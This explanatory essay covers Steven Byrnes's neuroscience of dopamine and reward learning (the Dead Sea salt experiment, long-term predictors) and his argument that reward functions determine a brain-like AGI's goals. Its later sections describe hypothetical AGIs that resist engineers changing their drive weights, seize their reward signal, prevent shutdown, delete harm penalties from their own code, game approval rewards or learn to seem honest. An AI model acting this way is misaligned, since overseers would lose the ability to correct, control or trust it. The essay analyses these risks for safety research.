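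Byrnes's test case was an animal that is calm when a red light warns of a shock. The amygdala then has to change the hypothalamus's state abruptly. Byrnes doubted that MOTIVATOR could do this, because the model's amygdala would first find a category to match the hypothalamus's current, calm activity. He had only skimmed the original paper and warned that he might have misunderstood it.

### The Dead Sea salt experiment

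The best evidence for innate circuitry between learned predictions and dopamine comes from Robinson and Berridge's *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”* (2013). They challenged the common view that a cue becomes desirable only through its past association with reward.

The researchers used rats that had never lacked salt. In the test cage, a lever came out of the wall for eight seconds, accompanied by a sound, and then a device sprayed extremely salty water into the rat's mouth. The rats found this disgusting and learned to avoid the lever, and one pressed itself against the opposite wall. The researchers then injected the rats with two drugs that produce a strong feeling of salt deprivation. When the lever next appeared, without any salt water, the rats went straight to it, jumped on it and gnawed it.

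A simple TD learner couldn't do this. All its experience of the lever was bad, so the lever's stored value would be negative, and the learner would need to taste the salt in its new state before that value could change. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009) describes earlier experiments with similar results, in which rats had learned to associate a sour or bitter taste with salt. Once they needed salt, they sought out the sour or bitter solution even without salt in it, and even if they had never tasted salt while deprived.

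Byrnes has used the salt experiment to develop his theory since 2020, when he wrote *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, which he later marked as deprecated. In his current explanation, given in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), the rat's learned predictors respond to the lever in the same way before and after the injection, by forecasting salt and perhaps triggering salivation. The hypothalamus and brainstem respond differently to that forecast after the injection because they contain an innate rule that salt is good when the body lacks it. The rule must be innate because these rats had never had a chance to learn it.

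Recordings confirm that the dopamine response to salt depends on the body's need for it. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019), the activity of dopamine neurons in rats fell below baseline when the animals tasted salt under normal conditions. After sodium depletion, the same taste produced peaks larger than those for sugar. But these neurons were responding to salt in the mouth, whereas the earlier experiment's crucial change was in the response to a lever. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) showed that a standard learner can reproduce the response to taste if its reward depends on bodily need. The 2009 model had already predicted that a cue's value could change without any new tasting. The lever result therefore requires some mechanism that re-evaluates old predictions according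 to current need, but it doesn't establish that Byrnes's mechanism is the right one.

An experiment by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine shows that animals don't always re-evaluate a reward when their needs change. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When tested thirsty, the rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Only rats that had previously drunk the sugar water while thirsty pressed the lever more.

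Byrnes attributes the difference to how far the lever is from the reward. In the salt experiment, the salt came as soon as the lever retracted. In the other experiment, the rat had to press the lever, walk to a food or water compartment, open a flap and then drink. He thinks predictions of bodily responses fade within seconds and a few intervening steps, so the innate circuits never receive a prediction of the drink. In support of this, rats in the same experiments that had learned to press the lever for food while hungry kept pressing it when full, but didn't open the flap to get the food. The smell of food near the flap might be enough to explain that result, but a more systematic study in 1995 also found that distant outcomes depended more on past experience than immediate ones did.

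If bodily predictions fade this quickly, something else must keep the rat pressing the lever. Byrnes proposes that it is a learned prediction of how good the outcome will be, which extends further into the future. The reward forecast in his 2021 proposal covered only about a second, which is too short to keep the rat pressing.

### The long-term predictor

Byrnes later called the 2021 proposal "very strange". Its replacement, in *The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning*, keeps the innate circuitry but changes how the predictor learns.

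The basic component is a short-term predictor, which uses supervised learning to forecast some signal a fraction of a second ahead, say 0.3 seconds. Its output goes to the Steering Subsystem, which sends back a training signal. Most of the time, the Steering Subsystem has no independent information, so it returns the predictor's own output. Byrnes calls this defer-to-predictor mode. Occasionally it has better information and sends its own signal instead, which he calls override mode. The target for each prediction is therefore:

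- in defer-to-predictor mode, the prediction made 0.3 seconds later
- in override mode, the correct value that the Steering Subsystem supplies 0.3 seconds later

Byrnes's first example is digestion. If an animal starts eating without enough digestive enzymes, innate circuitry overrides the predictor and signals for more. If the predictor has been signaling for enzymes for a long time and no food has come, the circuitry overrides it and stops production. Otherwise, the predictor's output determines how much enzyme the body makes.

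The loop can predict further ahead than 0.3 seconds because each prediction becomes the target for the one before it. A change in the output creates an error, so the predictor learns to avoid changes by giving the right answer sooner. Over many repetitions, it learns to forecast the next override, even if that is minutes away. TD learning works the same way, and by 2026 Byrnes was describing the long-term predictor as a hybrid of TD learning and supervised learning.

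Byrnes calls the brain's many predictors of this kind Thought Assessors. Most forecast bodily responses, but one forecasts valence, the brain's running judgement of whether the current thought is good or bad. Suppose you are cold and think of putting on a sweater that is upstairs. You have to climb the stairs for thirty seconds before you feel any warmth. During the climb, the valence predictor forecasts something good, and the Steering Subsystem uses that forecast as the actual valence, which keeps you walking. When you put the sweater on, innate circuits detect warmth and a pleasant touch, so they override the predictor with a positive valence.

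Textbook TD learning might need many trips to learn this, because the value would move back from the sweater one time step per trip. Byrnes points out that at this rate, learning to plan a holiday a month ahead would take about ten million holidays. He proposes instead that the idea of getting the sweater stays in mind from the bottom of the stairs until the sweater is on. Once the predictor associates that idea with something good, which could take as little as one experience, it gives a positive forecast throughout the climb. But the cortex still has to form the idea and hold on to it, which is a large part of the problem.

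The salt experiment also fits. When the lever appears, the rat's valence predictor forecasts something bad, but another predictor forecasts salt. The Steering Subsystem combines the salt forecast with the body's need for salt and overrides the negative forecast.

In the juice experiment, which has only a light and a juice reward, the new circuit gives the same errors as TD learning throughout training, because one learned value produces the responses to both the light and the juice. The 2021 explanation of why the response to the light grows faster than the response to the juice shrinks therefore no longer applies. Byrnes could recover that explanation by letting a salivation forecast override valence at the light, but the result would again depend on how fast each predictor learns.

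In June 2026 Byrnes added that the brain must sometimes switch off this learning. If your phone reminds you of an appointment while you are considering a step in a maths problem, your valence may change sharply, but the change has nothing to do with whether the step was a good idea. Byrnes proposes that the brain briefly sets the learning rate to zero when something grabs attention, perhaps through a pause in certain striatal neurons that release acetylcholine. He calls the result "TD learning with sporadic power outages".

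### Switch or summation

In standard reinforcement learning, value is the expected sum of future rewards, usually with less weight on later ones. Byrnes calls this "summation". In his "switch" version, the circuit switches between its own forecast and an override, so it learns the expected value of the next override, whenever that comes.

Suppose a stubbed toe produces a signal of −1 per second. Under summation without discounting, 20 seconds of pain has a value of −20 and 40 seconds has a value of −40. Under a switch, the value just before the pain is −1 in both cases. Byrnes prefers the switch because a stubbed toe that hurts twice as long doesn't seem twice as bad to him, and five minutes later he wouldn't remember how long it had hurt. The peak-end rule also supports the switch.

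The two versions agree if there is only one reward. AlphaGo, the Go program, got +1 for a win or −1 for a loss at the end of each game and nothing before that. For a switch, though, "nothing" must mean no override, because if each earlier move sent an override of 0, the predictor would learn to forecast 0.

An animal with a switch can still take later consequences into account. Byrnes imagines a tasty jelly bean that will cause a monster to bite off his arm tomorrow. The next override is the pleasant taste, but he wouldn't eat the jelly bean, because thinking about tomorrow would make the plan seem bad. This explanation again depends on the cortex bringing the right thought to mind.

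Byrnes's evidence for the switch is weak. The peak-end rule describes how people remember experiences, and the brain could add up rewards correctly while learning but still remember episodes by their peaks and endings. A more direct test would compare a cue that predicts one drop of juice with a cue that predicts the same drop and another a few seconds later. A summing predictor should respond about twice as strongly to the second cue, while a pure switch should respond equally to both. Byrnes thinks the brain probably does neither exactly, but something closer to a switch. He notes that either version can produce the same results as the other if reward can depend on value.

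### Could the loop become unstable?

A commenter with some knowledge of control theory worried that the output of a predictor that supplies its own training signal could oscillate. If the predictor forecasts 300 milliseconds ahead, a constant output produces no error in defer-to-predictor mode, but neither does any output that repeats every 300 milliseconds. The commenter argued that the risk depends on how strongly the feedback loop amplifies changes, and that an ideal predictor would be close to the point where oscillations begin, so slight variations could start them. The commenter suggested that this might help explain epileptic seizures.

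Byrnes replied that the predictor computes its output from its current inputs, so if those inputs stay the same and the synapses change slowly, the output must stay the same. He also suggested that the circuit might filter out rapid changes. The commenter answered that such a filter would make the animal too slow to flinch, and that slow changes in the synapses would stop it learning from rare events.

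Byrnes conceded the point about the filter, at least for flinching, but maintained that a brain can learn slowly and still respond quickly. He argued that if the brain learned a thousand times more slowly but had a thousand times as many experiences, it would end up with much the same predictor and flinch just as quickly. The commenter objected that people don't get hit by a million golf balls and can learn from very few examples. Byrnes suggested that the brain might get extra practice by replaying memories.

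Byrnes is right that the speed of learning and the speed of a trained response are separate. His argument against oscillation is less secure, because it requires the inputs to stay constant. He says a predictor can use signals from anywhere in the brain, which includes signals that its own output affects. For example, a fear predictor that raises the heart rate may then receive signals about the faster heartbeat. This feedback could make the loop unstable, depending on delays and connection strengths that he hasn't specified. A simulation could show which values keep the loop stable, but Byrnes had only run the algorithm in his head. He was optimistic that it would work with suitable settings and perhaps some minor changes.

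### Evidence for and against TD learning

In 2026, Mesa reported mouse experiments that favour TD learning specifically, which is evidence against the 2021 claim that no part of the brain does it. The results fit more easily with the long-term predictor, because it corrects each estimate using the next one.

Step-by-step TD learning predicts that the dopamine response moves gradually backwards from the reward to the cue during training. The 2021 proposal gives no particular reason to expect this. Byrnes recalls a paper that reported it, but he suspects that such shifts are rare because animals usually learn in far fewer repetitions than a gradual shift would require. With the long-term predictor, the response should jump straight to the cue when some input stays constant from cue to reward, and move gradually when every input changes along the way. An experimenter could test this by giving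 some animals a cue that lasts until the reward and others a series of different brief cues.

Dopamine neurons also seem to reflect different predictions of the same reward, some higher than others. Byrnes noted in 2021 that recent experiments had found something like distributional reinforcement learning, in which the brain learns a range of possible rewards as well as the average. One way to do this is to have many predictors that differ in how much they learn from good and bad surprises. Suppose a reward of 1 comes half the time. A predictor that learns equally from both kinds of surprise settles at 0.5. One that learns three times as much from good surprises settles at 0.75, where a good surprise (0.25) is a third the size of a bad one (0.75) but counts three times as much, so the steps up and down balance. A predictor with the opposite bias settles at 0.25. Both of Byrnes's versions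 and standard TD learning can include such a set of predictors, so the finding doesn't favour any of them.

Namboodiri's own theory is a more serious challenge. He proposes that dopamine helps an animal work out what caused a reward, rather than predict what will follow a cue, as in TD learning. If he is right, both of Byrnes's versions are wrong about the main dopamine signal for reward, because both compare a forecast with what happens next. Explaining the salt experiment would still require some way for the body's needs to change the value of an old cue. In his interview with Middlebrooks, however, Namboodiri describes TD learning as the best-established view and says he teaches it to graduate students instead of his own theory.

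## How reward signals would give a brain-like AGI its goals

At the end of *Big picture of phasic dopamine*, Byrnes argued that people may learn to build a brain-like AGI before they know which training signals to give it.

### The safety argument

The argument has four premises, one of which Byrnes leaves mostly implicit (number 3 here):

1. The brain's main learning algorithm starts out useless and, after some years of sensory data and innate signals, becomes a competent agent with plans and goals. A similar algorithm on a computer could do the same.
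2. Researchers may work out that algorithm before they understand the innate circuits that shape human motives.
3. The algorithm could become highly capable even with much simpler signals in place of the innate ones.
4. The signals have a large influence on what the agent ends up wanting.

Researchers would then train powerful systems on simple rewards and get agents with nonhuman goals. The researchers would have no reliable way to set, change or even identify those goals. Byrnes expected this to end in catastrophe. He called for research on what the reward function should be, whether people adapt it from the human one or design it from scratch.

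In support of the second premise, Byrnes pointed out that databases of brain anatomy keep improving and that automated search could fill the gaps. The innate circuits are a jumble of perhaps hundreds of things, including snake detectors, curiosity and social instincts. In 2021 he knew of almost nobody who was explicitly trying to reverse-engineer them. The premise is a forecast about where researchers will put their effort, so more funding for work on the hypothalamus and brainstem could make it wrong.

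The third premise can hold even though a learner probably needs something like curiosity to become capable at all. Engineers could find such signals by trial and error, since a system without them would perform badly. The same process wouldn't lead them to the signals that produce compassion, because a system might perform very well without it.

### Three evaluations of a plan

The 2021 post describes three ways the brain can evaluate the same plan. The first is the cached value, a quick estimate by the striatum. The striatum can make many of these estimates at once, and only plans with high estimates get the brain's full attention. Those plans then receive a second, slower and more accurate evaluation, the actual value, in which the hypothalamus and brainstem assess learned forecasts of dozens of bodily responses to the plan. The third is the reward, which comes when the animal carries out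 the plan and the innate circuits respond to what happens.

The cached value learns to match the actual value, which depends on information from the reward. Byrnes wasn't sure about the terms and saw no sharp line between actual value and reward. The scheme made him think that engineers could add predictors of their choice to an AGI to help people understand and control it. He didn't know what those predictors should forecast or where the correct answers for training them would come from.

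His later series on brain-like AGI gives a partial answer by proposing that the AGI learn a separate value estimate for each innate drive. Suppose an AGI with drives for curiosity and for following human norms is considering a plan. The curiosity predictor gives 0.8 and the norm predictor gives −0.5. With equal weights, the total is 0.3, so the AGI keeps the plan. An engineer can see that curiosity makes the plan attractive, even without understanding the plan. If the engineer doubles the weight on norms, the total becomes 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2, and the AGI drops the plan at once.

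Byrnes calls the first of these abilities "ersatz interpretability" because it answers only a few questions fixed in advance. It also depends on the norm predictor being accurate on plans unlike those it learned from, where learned predictors are least reliable. A reader objected that an AGI would try to stop an engineer from changing its weights if it understood what the engineer was about to do, since the change would defeat its current goals. Byrnes agreed and revised his text.

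### From a bite of cake to a plan

In the later series, Byrnes describes decision-making as a cycle. The cortex, in the role he calls the Thought Generator, produces a thought, which may be a plan, a memory or a daydream. The Thought Assessors, of which there may be hundreds or thousands, make forecasts that form a "scorecard" for the thought. The Steering Subsystem combines the scorecard with information about hunger, pain and so on, and assigns the thought a valence. If the valence is positive, the thought stays and can direct the muscles; otherwise, if it is negative, the cortex drops the thought and produces another.

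Byrnes uses the scorecard to explain how innate circuits can respond to concepts such as debt and popularity. The circuits receive only forecasts of things like a sweet taste or a racing heart, so they never need to identify the concepts.

Byrnes's main example is prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake that he ate once and has wanted ever since. Before the first bite, his cortex already had a concept of eating the cake, built by learning to predict what he sees, hears and feels. When he bit into it, taste signals went both to his cortex and to his brainstem, where innate circuits reacted more strongly than his Thought Assessors had predicted. The Steering Subsystem sent corrections, and the Thought Assessors linked the stronger reaction to whatever thought was active, in this case the thought of eating the cake. Byrnes calls this step credit assignment. From then on, the thought of eating prinsesstårta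 triggered a prediction of sweetness and a positive valence.

Byrnes uses the long-term predictor to explain how this liking leads to a plan. An idle thought about cake is often followed by an idea for getting some, then by a workable plan, and then by lifting a forkful to the mouth. The predictor learns that each stage tends to lead to the next, so valence rises with each stage. Moving from daydreaming to planning therefore feels like an improvement, and the new thought stays, while moving back lowers the valence. In Byrnes's example, this process leads him to drop hints to his family before his birthday.

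Other drives can interfere. Suppose he feels sick when he phones the bakery to order a cake for next week. A Thought Assessor predicts that he will eat, and because he feels sick, the Steering Subsystem makes the call slightly unpleasant. He may still order the cake, perhaps because he also likes to think of himself as someone who plans ahead.

The example explains how a taste could become a goal better than it explains how a brain plans to reach that goal, and the planning step is its weakest part. Byrnes originally suggested that valence rises as the concept of eating the cake becomes more active in the cortex. A reader objected that a vivid daydream about the cake would activate the concept far more than looking up a cash machine on the way to the shop, although only the second helps someone get the cake. In January 2026 Byrnes rewrote the passage and called his earlier version dubious.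 He now says that some signal in the cortex must distinguish workable plans from fantasies, and that the predictor learns to use it. He doesn't say what the signal is, and he would rather nobody worked out the details of the cortex's model of the world until safety research is further along.

### How an AGI could end up with the wrong goals

An AGI that learned this way would want things that appear as concepts in its model of the world. Its programmers would choose the reward function, and credit assignment would then attach value to some of those concepts, though either step could go wrong.

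The reward function may score the wrong thing. Byrnes's July 2026 FAQ, *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, discusses systems that choose actions by reinforcement learning (RL), which is trial-and-error learning from reward, or by searching through possible plans. One of its examples is a program that played a form of noughts and crosses on an infinite board. The programmer wanted a good player, but the score measured only wins. An evolutionary algorithm, which keeps the best-scoring variants of a program, produced one that won by requesting moves so far away that its opponent crashed.

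Better code may not solve this, because code can respond only to what it can detect. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes points out that a penalty for lying, which sounds sensible, is in practice the same as a penalty for getting caught lying, which sounds dangerous, because the reward function can't punish a lie that goes unnoticed.

Even with a good reward function, the AGI could learn a goal that doesn't match it, a problem called goal misgeneralisation. In Byrnes's model, an agent judges a plan by what its Thought Assessors currently forecast, which may differ from the reward the plan would bring. For example, Byrnes has never taken cocaine. He knows it would produce intense feelings, but the thought of taking it doesn't excite him, because his Thought Assessors learn from experience and barely respond to what he reads. An AGI could likewise know that its programmers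 wanted one thing and still want another.

Training until the goal matches the reward perfectly would create a different danger, because the AGI might then want the reward signal itself and try to seize control of it. Even if it wanted nothing else, it would know that people would shut it down and repair the fault, so it would have a reason to stop them first. Stopping the training early avoids this, but leaves the AGI with whatever goals it has by then, and no assurance about how they will apply to new situations.

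An agent may also try to protect its current goals from further training. Byrnes points out that in most versions of this kind of learning, a part of the reward function that has never been triggered has no effect on what the agent wants. If the programmers include a large penalty for harming people but the AGI has never harmed anyone, it has learned no aversion to doing so from that penalty. If it understands its own code, it might then delete the penalty as an obstacle to its other goals.

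When programmers see such faults in today's RL systems, they can usually fix them. Byrnes replies that this works because those systems can't do much harm and don't know that anyone is about to change them. An agent that plans well would anticipate the repair and take precautions against it.

### Rewards that depend on thoughts

In the 2025 essay, Byrnes calls for researchers to study reward functions as a subject in its own right. He says a 300-page RL textbook typically devotes a few paragraphs to what the reward should be and the rest to how to maximise it. He sees the same imbalance in neuroscience, where researchers interested in AI study the cortex and striatum much more than the hypothalamus. He also criticises the few leading figures who have proposed reward schemes for AGI, including Richard Sutton, David Silver and Yann LeCun, because he considers their analyses brief and flawed.

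Byrnes's own approach starts from the fact that human rewards depend partly on what a person is thinking, whereas most reward functions in AI score only actions and their results. A person can feel ashamed of a lie that nobody will ever discover, so a reward function that responds to thoughts might discourage an AGI from lying even when the lie would go undetected. But the reward function could respond to a thought only if something translated the thought into a form the function could use, and errors in that translation would be a new source of wrong rewards.

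In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes considers which human rewards would be worth copying and describes two that might help. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. Approval Reward works the same way when the friend is thinking about you, and Byrnes believes it also produces pride, a self-image and the wish to live up to social norms. He would leave out the versions that apply to enemies, which make people enjoy an enemy's pain and want to pick fights.

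Sympathy alone would be dangerous, because a powerful AGI that wanted only to maximise people's pleasure might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. Byrnes hopes that Approval Reward would prevent this by making the AGI proud of respecting what people want. He argues both sides of whether this would work in a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist.

The pessimist worries mainly that people behave well because they might get caught. Byrnes admits that when he is tempted to lie, he pictures himself being found out. An AGI much more powerful than humans would have no such fear. The optimist answers that Byrnes also minds being caught in lies that wouldn't upset anyone, but readily annoys people when he is confident he is right. This suggests that he cares more about being honest than being liked. Byrnes concludes that some good motives could survive an extreme imbalance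 of power, but only if they develop in the right way.

To explain what the right way might be, Byrnes imagines a man who becomes a proud wine connoisseur. The man may do so because people he admires like wine, or because he loves wine himself, comes to admire others who love it, and then takes pride in being like them. Byrnes prefers the second route for an AGI. An AGI that wanted a particular person's approval would probably learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest, because the person reacts to how honest it seems. An AGI with an innate dislike of confusion might instead come to take pride in understanding things and explaining them truthfully. Byrnes believes his own scrupulousness developed this way, but he hasn't worked out the mechanism and says nobody starting from scratch would propose anything so convoluted. Introspection by one unusually scrupulous person is also weak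 evidence for how a very different mind would develop.

In Asterisk, Adam Marblestone supports the wider programme. He argues that AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have barely explored training signals, which neuroscience could help with. He also argues that innate circuits shape social behaviour, citing work from Catherine Dulac's laboratory on a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that makes isolation unpleasant and increases social contact afterwards. He suggests comparing such circuits in related species with different social instincts, which would require very large brain-mapping projects. He warns that even a perfect understanding of how the human brain steers itself might not apply to an artificial superintelligence.

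### Would any reward be safe?

Byrnes tests proposed rewards by imagining an AGI that "ruthlessly maximizes" them. An AGI rewarded for each press of an "approve" button might get more presses by kidnapping its supervisor's children than by being helpful. Using a trained model as the judge doesn't solve this, because an AGI could find plans that score highly for reasons nobody intended, just as images that maximise an image classifier's output look bizarre to people.

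Byrnes accepts the objection that real agents don't maximise anything perfectly and may want many things at once, but he thinks such an AGI would still be dangerous if concern for people were not among its goals. An AGI that wanted a mixture of paperclips, staples and other office supplies would be as bad for humanity as one that wanted only paperclips.

His test also raises a problem for his own proposal, since an AGI could maximise sympathy ruthlessly too. He replies that a strong enough Sympathy Reward will overwhelm everything else and a weak enough one will do nothing, so at some strength in between it should matter without taking over. This shows at most that a balance exists, not that the resulting behaviour would be good or that the same setting would still work once the AGI had become much more capable. Byrnes says the right setting is an open question.

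### Reward or culture?

People learn much of their morality from those around them, but Byrnes argues that culture needs some innate drive to work on, so the reward function would matter even for an AGI with a good upbringing. One can ask why a hunger striker cares about freedom, then ask why about each answer, until the explanation reaches something that simply feels good or bad. An RL agent whose reward is always zero would never start fighting for justice, whatever it observed.

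This is a good argument that some innate drive is necessary, but it doesn't show how much of human kindness comes from the drive and how much from culture. On Byrnes's account, Approval Reward leads people to adopt the values of those they admire, so the same drive could make one person honest and another cruel. He accepts that human drives might produce different behaviour in an AGI without a human body or childhood. He also thinks engineers would have an advantage over parents, because they could choose whose approval the AGI wants.

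### Do language models make the argument irrelevant?

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn by predicting human text. Companies then train them further, partly with RL. Marblestone notes that if LLMs are enough for general intelligence, Byrnes's model of the brain has little relevance to AI safety.

Byrnes argues that LLMs won't be enough to reach AGI. In 2025 he wrote that LLMs can't found and run companies as humans can, and that a person can learn to drive in about a week, while experts needed 15 years and billions of dollars to develop self-driving cars. Readers replied that a learner driver already has years of experience with the world, and that people have spent a century redesigning roads and cars to suit human drivers. The driving comparison therefore exaggerates how efficiently the brain learns.

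By 2026 LLMs were producing new mathematics, including results on the unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and on the Jacobian conjecture in algebra. In the discussion of his post *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, Byrnes replied that mathematicians can understand such results with concepts they already have or can learn from human textbooks. By contrast, he said, the game-playing program AlphaZero used RL and search to surpass centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go within 72 hours. He thinks LLMs absorb what humans have built up and then adjust it slightly.

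These results are still discoveries, and they rule out any simple claim that imitation confines a model to what people already know. Byrnes makes the narrower claim that humans can figure things out over long periods, building new fields on top of other new fields, in a way that LLMs never will. He states this without defending it and finds it hard to turn into concrete predictions. In June 2026 he said he regretted writing that LLMs would "plateau", since they may keep improving at some things, as chess engines do, while remaining bad at others that matter. But unless he predicts which tasks LLMs will remain unable to do, their progress can hardly count against his view, and other people have little reason to share his confidence.

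He also believes that LLMs are safer than the systems he worries about, because they get most of their behaviour from imitating people. By his estimate, an hour of computing spent on RL gives a model far less information than an hour spent on imitation. A commenter objected that the amount of information matters less than what it changes, since a model needs a great deal of information to learn which pastry a particular bakery is famous for, but perhaps very little to acquire a new goal. Byrnes mostly agreed but added that goals can come from imitation too. RL could therefore have a large effect on a model's goals even though it supplies little of the information, and Byrnes thinks RL makes LLMs somewhat more ruthless.

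Byrnes's safety argument applies to anyone who builds a powerful agent by RL and search, so it doesn't depend on LLMs failing. The FAQ lists several groups that are trying to build one, including new companies led by Silver and LeCun, and Byrnes's employer, Astera. Some of the argument may also apply to LLMs. A reader of the 2025 essay pointed out that companies already turn written principles into rewards by having one model judge another's answers, and that few people study how different rewards would change the result.
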